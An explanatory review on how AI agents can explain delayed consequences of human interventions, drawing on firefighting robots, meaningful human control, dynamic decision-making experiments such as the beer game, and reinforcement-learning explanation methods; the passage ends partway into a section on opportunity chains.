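# Explaining delayed consequences to support timely human intervention in human-agent teams

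## What is a delayed control effect, and what is a timely intervention?

A human-agent team is one or more people and one or more AI agents, either software or robots, working towards a shared goal. The agents do much of the work on their own, but the people can intervene by stopping an agent, overriding one of its decisions, taking over a decision or changing its instructions. Some interventions work immediately, while others show their effect only minutes, hours or many steps later. The gap between an intervention and its effect is the effect delay. If a person waits until a delayed intervention is obviously needed, it may be too late to help. One proposed remedy is a consequence explanation, in which the agent states what will or may happen if the person acts, waits or leaves things alone.

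One example is the firefighting robots described in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024), which explore and extinguish fires in buildings too dangerous for people. The Rotterdam fire department already uses them. The robots carry thermal cameras, temperature and explosion sensors, and a fire hose. Firefighters still steer most of them by remote control, but people in the field strongly want robots that act more on their own, to reduce the operator's workload.

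Suppose a partly autonomous robot is searching the third floor of a burning block of flats for victims. A rescue leader outside redirects it to keep the fire out of a stairwell. The robot has to leave the room, cross the floor and get water onto the flames, which then take time to die down. For several minutes, the leader's screen looks much as it would have without the order.

Three delays separate the first sign of trouble from the leader's knowledge that the order has worked. First, the leader has to notice the problem and decide what to do. Second, the order needs time to take effect. Third, a sensor or firefighter has to confirm the outcome, which may happen some time after the stairwell becomes safe. The effect delay is the sum of the second and third delays. A better alarm shortens only the first delay, and a faster robot shortens only the second.

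Nuclear safety engineers use a similar division. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2006 draft guide to what plant staff do by hand during a fire, separates diagnosis time from implementation time. Diagnosis time covers examining the data and deciding to act. Implementation time covers fetching equipment, travelling to the right place, doing the job and checking that it worked. Both must fit within the available time, which runs from the cue for the action to the moment of harm.

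### The intervention window

The intervention window is the period in which an intervention can still prevent the harm or secure the benefit. With a long effect delay it closes well before the harm occurs, and a warning has to come earlier still:

latest moment to alert = time of harm − effect delay − time to read and decide

In an example with invented figures, the fire will reach the stairwell at minute 20. A new deployment needs 12 minutes to take effect, so the leader must order it by minute 8. The leader needs 3 minutes to read the alert and decide, so the agent must give its alert by minute 5 (20 − 12 − 3 = 5). At that point the stairwell may be clear and the search going well, and the leader may see no reason to change the plan.

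If the agent gives no alert and the leader first sees smoke in the stairwell at minute 10, ten minutes remain for a response that takes fifteen. In its later guidance on fire risk analysis, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysts add the time for diagnosis to the time for execution, including travel, and set the probability of failure to 1 if the sum exceeds the time available. Under that rule, a leader who relies on seeing smoke has a failure probability of 1, regardless of skill.

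The formula assumes that the effect is visible as soon as it occurs. If the outcome takes longer to become visible, the deadline for preventing harm still depends on when the measure works, but the extra wait takes away the leader's chance to correct a mistake. In the stairwell example, trial and error is impossible even without an extra wait. A second attempt would have to start by minute 8. The first attempt takes 12 minutes to show a result, and the leader needs 3 minutes to think before each attempt, so the first alert would have been due ten minutes before minute 0. The leader therefore has only one attempt and has to judge it by its expected result.

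An alert at minute 5 also leaves no spare time. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that a crew completes within the available time once in three attempts is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. For this reason, the commission's guide calls for timed demonstrations, and the commission drew on a panel of experts to decide how much margin to add. In the stairwell example, the fire's arrival at minute 20 is a forecast. If the fire could arrive as early as minute 16, a safe alert has to come by minute 1.

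### Forms of intervention and the foresight they need

Some interventions require much more planning than others. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks them on six levels by the planning required. The ranking draws on action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan, act and learn from feedback. The table places four common forms of intervention on that scale.

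| Form | Example | Level | What the person has to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a while | A driver pauses automatic parking until a group of children has passed | 1 | When the system can safely resume |
| Override | A manager changes the quantity in an order that a warehouse system has placed | 2 | The result of the change in this one case |
| Temporary takeover | A driver steers past a construction site, then hands control back | 2 | Little beyond the next few moments, because feedback is immediate |
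| Changed rules for later | A householder cuts back automatic watering for several days | 5 | The state of the garden days ahead |

The table omits three levels: changes to data, thresholds or rules that act on the current process (level 3), experiments (level 4) and interventions with side effects on other processes (level 6). At level 4, a plant operator might raise an alarm threshold to see whether a pump really is about to fail. At level 6, someone might postpone running several energy-hungry appliances in a smart home until the sun is back.

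An intervention often ranks higher on the scale because its effect comes late. Herrmann argues that the less direct the feedback is, the more planning and anticipation a person needs to get the desired result. Redirecting the robot requires the foresight of level 5 because the result is 12 minutes away, even though it looks like a simple override and takes one command on a screen. Herrmann derived the levels by analysis and did not test them on users, so their order of difficulty is plausible but unmeasured.

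Herrmann also uses "intervention" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean a temporary change after which the system resumes its normal work. This excludes an emergency stop, which ends the process and may require an awkward restart, and a reconfiguration, which lasts. Even a stop can have a delayed effect. Some truck drivers switch off the automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it on again. The assistant turns off instantly, but the risk of a rear-end collision stays higher for the rest of the journey. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant only for a preset time.

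### Control in advance and control in the moment

People can decide how an agent should handle a problem before it arises. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises or shortly before. Before take-off, a commander can forbid a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians. During the flight, an operator can watch the drone's camera and direct it higher when civilians appear. The commander must guess what the drone will encounter but has time to think, which the operator may not. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

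Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list conditions that can rule out live supervision: broken communications, threats that require a response faster than any person can give, more systems than the staff can watch, and information too complex for a person to process. People then have to rely on limits they set beforehand, such as a permitted area, a time limit or criteria for aborting the mission. According to Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, a person can approve every action when decisions are far apart, as in planning a trajectory, but supervision without approval of each step makes more sense when human decisions may come too slowly.

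Nuclear plant operators use prior control to save diagnosis time. When they detect a fire, they take certain preventive actions straight from the procedure, sometimes before any damage shows, while reactive actions have to wait for an undesired change and a diagnosis. A standing order to defend the stairwell whenever the fire threatens it would similarly save the rescue leader the 3 minutes of deliberation, moving the latest useful trigger from minute 5 to minute 8. However, the robot would then abandon its search for victims even when the leader would have wanted it to continue.

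With a long effect delay, an order combines the time pressure of real-time control with the guesswork of prior control. At minute 8 the leader is following the fire live, but the order commits the robot to a situation at minute 20 that nobody has seen yet.

Distance adds to the difficulty. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with a dog-shaped robot. Participants reported feeling less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Several also objected to gaining control if it meant a higher workload, for instance from having to approve many of the robot's actions. These remarks concern experienced control, the control people feel they have, and do not show whether the soldiers would have intervened at the right moments.

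### Situation awareness

At minute 5, the leader lacks foresight more than information. Human-factors research treats foresight as a standard part of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels. At the first level, perception, the leader sees that temperatures on the second floor are rising. At the second, comprehension, the leader understands that the rise means the fire is moving along the corridor towards the stairs. The third, projection, is the ability to foresee the near future, in this case that the fire will reach the stairwell at about minute 20.

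When an intervention works immediately, the first two levels may be enough, because the leader can wait for the danger to appear and then respond. If the effect is delayed, the leader also needs to project what the building will be like at minute 20, both with the new deployment and without it, and weigh the victims the robot might have found in the meantime. A consequence explanation supplies that projection. A feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to the agent's output, so the leader still has to work out what will happen next.

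### Meaningful human control

People disagree about whether someone with a working stop button is really in control. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people can influence an AI system knowingly and in time, and so remain responsible for what it does. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medicine and firefighting.

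A NATO research group described human control in a way that suits delayed effects well. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) report in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that the group asked that people be able to make "informed choices in sufficient time" to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, whether immediate or future. They interpret this as covering both responses that arrive within seconds and responses that take months. Boardman and McNeish give the same wording as the working description of a later NATO group, and add six dimensions of control, each a matter of degree: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

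Diplomats call it nominal human control when people lack the time or understanding to make a difference. A leader who receives the alert at minute 10 has only nominal control, because no new deployment can save the stairwell, even though every button works and the video is clear. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a car that unexpectedly hands control to its driver in a difficult traffic situation, and the driver is then blamed for faults in the car's design.

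The best-known philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), sets two necessary conditions for such control. One of them, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts changed. The paper illustrates a failure of tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which worked until it was shown a husky in snow.

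Effect delay makes this condition harder to meet because reasons can change before an order has fully taken effect. Suppose the leader learns at minute 12 that everyone who needed the stairwell has left by another exit. Unless the leader can recall the robot, it will keep serving a purpose that nobody still has.

The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understood the system and its possible effects. Responsibility may lie in a choice made before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash but is still responsible, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive later. Similarly, responsibility for the stairwell at minute 20 traces back to the leader's choice at or before minute 8, but only if the leader could have known then what would follow. If the alert came too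 late through no fault of the leader, responsibility moves to the people who designed or approved the alert.

Neither the law nor the military has settled on one definition of meaningful human control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still vague and contested among lawyers. Another NATO report, which GovConExec dates to 14 January 2026, identifies 17 methods for securing human control, from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness. Its authors see no universal solution, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*.

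Researchers also measure control in different ways. Van der Waa and colleagues distinguish experienced control, which they assess with questionnaires and interviews, from whether the team's behaviour complied with ethical guidelines and the person's own values. Feelings of control can shift with timing alone. The health professionals in their simulated triage task felt less control when consequences emerged late.

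Verhagen and colleagues propose counting interventions as well, for robots that hand morally sensitive decisions to a person and make the others themselves. When the robot wrongly keeps a sensitive decision, the person's taking it over counts as a hit and letting it pass counts as a miss. Taking over a decision that the robot was right to keep is a false alarm. This count separates correct interventions from needless ones, which a questionnaire about felt control cannot do, but it ignores timing. Under this scoring, an order to defend the stairwell at minute 9 would be a hit even though the fire would reach the stairwell before it could be defended.

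## How do people misjudge systems that respond late?

People tend to control slow systems badly, even when the system is simple and they know it is slow. For example, a cook may turn off an electric hob when the food is done and still burn it, because the coils stay hot. Psychologists study such mistakes with microworlds, which are simulations where a person makes a series of decisions while the situation changes, both on its own and in response to those decisions. Most of the experiments below involve no AI agent, but they show what people get wrong when nobody tells them the consequences in advance.

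Delays differ in kind as well as length, but the different kinds look alike to the person waiting. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three. Dead time is the wait before a system begins to respond to a decision, the time constant is the time the decision needs to take effect, and information delay is the later wait for news of the result. For the firefighting robot, dead time might be the seconds before it turns round, and the time constant might be the time it takes to cross the floor and fight the flames.

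### Waiting for visible trouble

Someone who responds to a growing problem based only on its current size will send too little help, because the problem grows while the help is on its way. Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, studied this with simulated forest fires. The player is a fire chief who watches a map and sends out firefighting units. The fire spreads while the units travel, so the chief has to send as many as it will require when they arrive.

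Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* summarises earlier findings from a line of research that includes Brehmer and Allard's 1991 work on feedback delay. Players learned to cope with travel time by responding fast and with many units, but dead time and late reports gave them considerable trouble. Brehmer and Nählinder tentatively suggest that this is because players can watch a unit travel but have to infer the other delays. If so, an agent that works out of its operator's sight creates the kind of delay that people handle worst.

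Even when people allowed for travel time, they did so only roughly. Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students 28 fires to fight with eight units. Eight fires started close enough for one unit to put out, eight were distant and needed four units each, and the rest were there to keep players from guessing what was coming. On average, players sent 4.2 units to the distant fires, which was about right, but they also sent 3.2 to the close ones. They still lost 5.7 squares of forest to each distant fire, when correct orders from the starting positions would have limited the loss to 4. They apparently sent enough units but put some in the wrong places.

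The students also avoided the problem by moving nearly all their units away from the base to better positions across the map before each fire broke out. In a second experiment, with 40 students, players who could not do this no longer distinguished between fires that needed one unit and fires that needed four. Positioning units in advance is a sensible form of prior control, and many American cities place their fire stations on the same principle. Sending everything at once is also sensible if there are units to spare. But the rescue leader has only one robot, and the time it spends on the stairwell leaves less time to search for victims.

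### Correcting again before the first correction has worked

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working-paper version of a 1989 article, gives the example of a hungry diner who orders a meal every time the waiter passes and stops only when food arrives. The diner ends up with a table full of dinners. The diner is right to consider hunger when ordering, but forgets the dinners already on order.

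The same mistake can set off a lasting swing. In this invented example, a shop sells 4 cases of beer a week, wants 20 in stock, and receives deliveries three weeks after ordering. In week 1 a leak spoils 8 cases, leaving 12, and nothing else disturbs the shop. Each week, one manager orders 4 cases to replace the week's sales, plus however many cases the stock is short of 20. Another manager does the same but subtracts any extra cases already on their way.

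| Week | Order, ignoring cases on the way | Resulting stock | Order, counting cases on the way | Resulting stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 0 | 36 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 | 32 | 4 | 20 |
| 11 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 20 |

(Stock is what remains each week after the delivery and the week's sales.)

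Both managers see the same shelf for the first three weeks. The one who looks only at the shelf orders the missing 8 cases three times and has 16 too many by week 6. That manager then stops ordering until the surplus is gone. By then nothing is on the way, so the stock keeps falling. In week 13 the shop is as short of stock as it was after the leak, and the cycle repeats without another leak.

A rescue leader could make the same mistake by redirecting the robot at minute 8, seeing at minute 12 that the fire has not shrunk, and sending a second robot.

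Sterman observed this behaviour in the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders from the next one up the chain, and they may not talk to each other. An order takes at least three weeks to arrive. Players pay $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1 a week for each case they owe a customer. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week from then until the game stops, at about week 36.

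Sterman analysed 11 games with reliable records, played by 44 students and executives. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Weekly customer demand had risen by only 4 cases, but factory orders climbed from 4 to an average peak of 32. Large backlogs gave way to large surpluses a few weeks later.

To find the cause, Sterman fitted each player's orders to a rule:

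order = expected demand + α × (missing stock + β × shortfall in orders on the way)

Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the orders on the way that the player takes into account. If more is on the way than the player needs, the shortfall is negative and reduces the order. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in players' orders. Costs in Sterman's simulations were lowest when α and β were both 1, as they are for the second manager in the table. The first manager has an α of 1 and a β of 0. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of what they had on order.

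Two factory players show how much it matters to account for beer that is already on its way. The player in the Grizzly team, with an α of 0.65 and a β of 0, ignored that beer. This player ordered about two thirds of the missing amount three weeks in a row before any of it arrived, and later had 69 cases in stock. The player in the Suds team faced even larger orders from the distributor but took full account of the beer on its way, and began to cut orders before the backlog had peaked.

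Time pressure and a lack of communication between players can't fully explain the mistakes, though they may have made the game harder. Sterman reports that people made the same mistakes in a single-player investment game with full information and no time limit.

The effect of a delay's length is less clear. In *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, players of a stock-management game scored worse the longer the delay. In Diehl's *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989), players adjusted production to meet varying sales, and production in turn raised or lowered sales, either at once or after two or four periods. Strong feedback from production to sales hurt performance, but a longer delay made no measurable difference. However, only nine people completed the experiment, and the delay applied only to the side effect on sales. Production changed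 the stock without that delay, so the result is weak evidence about people whose main action takes effect late. Diehl continued the work with Sterman in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995).

### Blaming the wrong decision

After the beer game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customer demand had been. Most drew a wave, with demand rising to a peak of 12 to 40 cases and then collapsing. Some refused to believe the real figures. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings, and many reported feeling helpless, much as health professionals in the triage simulation felt less in control. Many also thought they would have done better with a better forecast of demand, but even a perfect forecast does not stop someone from repeatedly reordering beer that is already on its way.

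When several AI agents give advice, people have more agents they could blame for a bad result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), people played a naval game in which each player commands five aircraft, protects one carrier and attacks another. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player has 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to send to each task. One AI adviser recommends a number for defence and another recommends a number for attack. Each aircraft flies for at most two minutes, so a player who launches all five early has none left for later. The analysis covers 26 people who played six games each.

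Neither adviser was fully reliable. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, but players scored best when they sent them later and gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less.

Players reacted more strongly to losses than to gains. Players with risky strategies often changed them after a bad game and mostly kept them after a good one. Players with already defensive strategies changed little after a bad game. Players tended to become more cautious after a heavy loss than after a large win (p = 0.043), but there was no reliable difference between small losses and small wins.

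After a bad game, many players who had attacked early attacked later in the next one and left their defence as it was, though changing their defence would have helped more. In effect, they departed from the attack adviser's recommendation and kept following the defence adviser's. Parakh and Feigh infer that players misjudged which decisions, and which adviser, had caused the loss, and suggest that players held aircraft back because they felt they had defended too little.

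That reading is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The researchers did not vary the delay, so they had no group with immediate results for comparison, and a running score showed players how the battle was going. They also inferred blame from how people played, but a player who became more careful after losing would have behaved in much the same way. They asked players after every game whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but did not analyse the answers. The ideal defence is also an estimate, since it is the strategy that scored best in these games.

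### Acting more often with an AI teammate

People may also act more when they believe that a teammate is an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings, with each member controlling one part of its movement. Ten teams were openly all human. In twelve others, the third member was "Alice", a hidden human expert presented as an advanced AI.

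The teams with Alice passed through fewer rings, although an expert was flying with them. The gap was negligible with large rings and appeared with smaller ones. Alice made about as many control movements as the third person in the all-human teams, but Alice's teammates made significantly more than their counterparts did, and they talked less. Qin and colleagues think people were compensating for faults they saw in the supposed AI, and that this disturbed the team's coordination. They did not test that explanation separately, and they did not vary delay.

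Each person was steering their own part of the craft and did not override Alice, so these movements were not interventions in the sense used here. Still, the teams whose human members acted more finished with worse results, so an explanation that leads people to intervene more often has not necessarily helped them.

### Do practice and better feedback help?

Practice helps people score better without teaching them much about the delay. Brehmer and Elg tested this by giving 46 students 60 training fires, each of which required either one unit or two. The program displayed "good" after a correct decision, and after a wrong one it made students watch the best solution play out before they could continue. Their decisions didn't change over the 60 fires, and they didn't learn the time constants. Instead, they tended to send more units than necessary, which Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than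 sorry".

Business simulations show similar results. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, players improved on average over repeated trials but gained no insight into how the market worked, and complex feedback hurt their performance as much as before. Players in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity* also improved with repetition, but there was evidence that delay kept them from applying what they had learned to other versions of the game. A rescue leader is in a worse position than these players because buildings burn differently and there may be no second attempt.

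Telling people how things turned out does little by itself. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* describes earlier studies in which this outcome feedback failed to improve performance, then tests two alternatives on people managing simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback, which is information about how the task works and how their own decisions relate to it, did best, followed by those who received feedforward, which is guidance given beforehand. Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008), in *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system*, distinguish feedback on past performance from control feedback, which helps people set a short-term goal for their next action. A student's grade average shows how well the year has gone, but the student needs control feedback to decide what to do this evening.

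A format that helps people perform may not help them learn. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, Atkins, Wood and Rutgers gave people the same kind of inventory information as either graphs or tables. The graph group performed better, but the table group showed stronger signs of learning. More information also helps only partly. When players of the beer game can see everyone's stock, the swings shrink somewhat, but players still give too little weight to the orders on the way.

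Direct training has better support, though the evidence is thin. In *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*, Hermida and Güss trained half of their participants on 16 common errors before they ran a simulated chocolate company or fought simulated fires, and report some benefit. Bois, in *Decision Support within Complex Systems*, reports that other attempts to reduce people's misjudgements of feedback have had mixed results.

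None of these experiments tested an agent that explains consequences before each decision, but they suggest what its explanations should contain. Telling the leader that the robot needs 12 minutes is probably not enough, since people who know about a delay still fail to allow for it. The agent should work out the consequences of the delay itself and explain them every time, because people carry over so little of what they learn from one case to the next.

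After the order, the agent would also have to remind the leader that help is on its way and that the screen will not change before a certain time. Otherwise the leader may see no change and give a second order. Misplaced blame is harder to prevent, because it arises only once the result is known. Recording a forecast for each option at the time of the decision would at least let the leader compare the result with what was expected.

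## What can an agent explain about consequences, and how does it work them out?

An agent can explain a decision in several ways, but most kinds of explanation leave the person to work out what will happen next. Suppose the rescue leader asks at minute 5 why the robot is still searching for victims instead of defending the stairs. The table lists five kinds of answer, with invented details.

| Kind of explanation | What the robot might answer | What the leader still has to work out |
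|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "I am 80% sure that searching is the best choice." | Why, and what happens if the choice is wrong |
| Feature attribution | "The warm shape in the next room counted most, then the clear stairwell." | What either of these will lead to |
| Contrastive | "I am searching instead of defending the stairs because a victim is probably close by." | Whether the stairs can wait |
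| Counterfactual | "If the corridor below had been above 200 degrees, I would have gone to the stairs." | When it will get that hot, and whether that is too late |
| Consequence | "If I keep searching, the fire will probably reach the stairs at about minute 20." | Whether to accept that, and when to act |

The confidence figure is easy to misread because it measures how confident the robot is in its choice, not how well it predicts things will turn out. The robot could be 99% confident that searching is the best option and still predict that the fire will spread to the stairwell.

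These kinds of explanation overlap. For example, "If you sent me now, the stairs would stay clear" is both a consequence explanation and a counterfactual one. A contrastive explanation can compare either the reasons for two options or their consequences.

A contrastive explanation compares two options and can leave out whatever they share, but the reader then has to keep the other option in mind, so it isn't always easier to use. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports a user study that compared contrastive explanations with complete ones. The complete explanations were generally more effective than the contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. The study concerned an agent's overall behaviour, so it bears only indirectly on a single urgent decision, but it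 is a reason to state both outcomes in full when they fit into a sentence or two.

### Acting, waiting and leaving things alone

A consequence explanation can describe four different things:

- the agent's plan: "I will finish this floor in ten minutes and will probably find a victim."
- the person's intervention: "If you send me to the stairwell now, it will probably stay clear."
- inaction: "If nobody acts, the fire will reach the stairwell at about minute 20."
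- a later intervention: "If you send me after minute 8, I will probably be too late."

If the leader does nothing, the robot follows its plan, so the plan and inaction lead to the same future. Explanations of the two still differ, because an account of a plan tends to cover only what the agent is trying to achieve. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for telling intended outcomes apart from side effects. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good as the one it chose if that other action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

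The robot intends to find the victim, because it would have no reason to prefer searching if defending the stairwell were certain to find the victim too. The burning stairwell is a side effect: if the stairwell were certain to burn either way, defending it would be no more attractive to the robot. A robot that explained only its intentions would leave out the burning stairwell, which is what the leader most needs to know about.

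The leader can judge how long it is possible to wait only by knowing the consequences of both inaction and a later intervention. The fire's arrival time alone would seem to leave 15 minutes to spare, but only the forecast for a later order accounts for the delay before that order takes effect.

The plant operator in Herrmann's pump example can test the warning by ignoring it and seeing what happens, which does little harm if a spare pump is ready. The rescue leader has no other stairwell to fall back on, so the agent has to use a model to predict what inaction would lead to.

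### The benefit of intervening, now or later

To compare acting now with acting later, the agent needs to put a value on each choice:

benefit of intervening at time t = expected loss without intervention − (expected loss with intervention at time t + cost of intervening)

In this invented example, four people will need the stairwell. Each has a 60% risk of harm if nobody acts, 10% if the leader redirects the robot now, and 45% if the leader redirects it in five minutes. Redirecting the robot at either time interrupts its search upstairs, which creates a 50% chance of losing one victim it would otherwise have saved, an expected loss of 0.5 people.

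| Choice | Expected harm at the stairwell | Cost | Total expected loss | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 × 0.60 = 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | – |
| Redirect now | 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Redirect in five minutes | 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Waiting five minutes reduces the benefit from 1.5 to 0.1. The robot should therefore tell the leader:

"If you send me to the stairwell now, the risk to the four people there falls from 60% to 10%, but if you wait five minutes, it falls only to 45%. Either way, there is a 50% chance that we lose a victim up here."

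The order stops being worthwhile when the risk remaining after it reaches 47.5%, because the expected loss is then 2.4 with or without it. If that risk rises steadily from 10% to 45%, by seven percentage points a minute, this happens about 5 minutes and 20 seconds from now. After that, an order might still help someone at the stairwell, but it would increase the overall expected loss.

In this example, the leader would do more harm than good by waiting five minutes to learn whether anyone is still using the stairs. That information could reduce the expected loss by at most 0.5, by preventing a needless deployment, while the delay would add 1.4.

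The robot gives the risks separately because the figures 1.5 and 0.1 count the possible victim upstairs the same as each person at the stairwell, a value judgement that a leader might have reasons to disagree with. The result for a late order is also sensitive to the risk estimate. If the true risk without intervention is 50%, redirecting the robot now still has a benefit of 1.1, but redirecting it in five minutes has a benefit of −0.3.

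### Running a model forward

The robot can estimate these risks most directly by simulating each choice. It starts a model of the building from the present situation and runs it many times with no order, with an order now and with an order in five minutes. If the people at the stairwell come to harm in 600 of 1,000 runs without an order, the estimated risk is 60%. With that many runs, chance moves the estimate by only a percentage point or two. Larger errors come from the model or from sensors that give the wrong location for the fire.

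Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, developed a method that uses simulation to answer users' questions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In their example, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up first and then right, rather than right to the wall and then up.

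The method first turns the question into an alternative policy. The agent already has a Q-value for each action in each situation, which is the total future reward it expects if it takes that action. The method adds a bonus for the actions the user asked about:

Q_alternative(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + Q_question(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Near the starting point, the bonus is large enough to make the agent prefer the user's actions, but it fades as the simulation moves away, so the simulated agent follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its own policy. An intervention often works the same way, and a leader who redirects a robot also needs to know what it will do after carrying out the order.

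A transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next situation, then simulates both policies. Designers who don't have such a model can train one alongside the agent. Classifiers translate the simulated situations into terms such as "next to a trap", and the agent reports the outcomes that occur under one policy but not the other.

Errors can enter at each stage. If nobody has trained a classifier for "stairwell blocked", the agent can't mention a blocked stairwell even when its simulation contains one. The agent can also leave out serious risks if it describes only the most probable path, which is one option that van der Waa and colleagues propose. Suppose a ceiling has a 40% chance of collapsing at each step. The ceiling is always more likely to hold at the next step, so the agent never mentions a collapse, although the chance of one within five steps is 92%. A person deciding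 whether to intervene needs to hear about such risks, which the agent could find by running many simulations.

The simulation also has to cover a period longer than the effect delay. A robot that simulated only ten minutes ahead would predict the lost search time but none of the benefit at the stairwell. Discounting can have a similar effect, because reinforcement learning agents often give less weight to rewards further in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, an outcome 12 minutes away counts for only 28% of its value.

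Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which ones best helped them understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The best single action was usually obvious in the study's simple grid, which may account for part of the preference. The study measured what people liked, so it does not show whether the explanations helped them foresee events. It also did not compare acting now with acting later, though a designer could make that comparison by starting the alternative policy partway through the simulation.

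### Recording what the agent expects

A simulation shows what the model predicts, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) tries to explain the agent's own expectations. It proves that nobody can reliably recover these from the agent's Q-values after training if the task has several equally good policies. In the paper's example, an agent eventually earns a reward of 2 whether it moves up or down. Both moves have a Q-value of 2, so nobody can tell from the Q-values where the agent expects to end up.

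The same problem could affect the rescue robot. Suppose finding the victim adds 10 points to its score and losing the stairwell subtracts 4. Searching gives a 60% chance of finding the victim and a 50% chance of losing the stairwell, so its value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. Defending the stairwell removes the risk of losing it but gives only a 40% chance of finding the victim, so its value is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The robot therefore rates the two actions equally, although the leader would want to know that searching is more likely to find the victim but could lose the stairwell.

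Yau and colleagues solve this by keeping a second record during training, which they call a belief map. It holds the number of times the agent expects to visit each state, and the agent updates it in the same way as the Q-values:

Q ← Q + α × (reward + γ × Q at the next step − Q)

H ← H + α × (one visit to the current state + γ × H at the next step − H)

H is the belief map, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The two rules have the same form, so if both records start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results always gives the Q-value. The explanation therefore matches the values the agent acts on.

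Such a record can reveal mistaken expectations. For example, one agent learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of past games. It overestimated the chance of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped too early. A simulation that used the true odds would not have shown why it stopped early. In a taxi-driving task, the belief maps for the two best actions revealed two equally good routes.

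The method has to run during training, so designers can't add it to an agent that has already been trained. It suits small problems best. The guarantee does not hold for deep neural networks, which start from random settings. The maps were still informative in the experiments, though. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong account of an agent's intention could lead people to make unnecessary or harmful corrections. They did not test the explanations on users.

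A belief map also doesn't show when each event will happen, which matters to someone facing a deadline. It adds up visits to each state over the whole future, so it could show that the fire will probably reach the stairwell but not when. Designers could include the time in each state, but this would greatly increase the number of states to learn.

### Explaining what an action makes possible

Some interventions help only because they make a later action possible. Opening a fire door does nothing to a fire on the stairs, but it may let the robot bring its hose through ten minutes later. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, the water freezes, and the next day someone slips on the ice.

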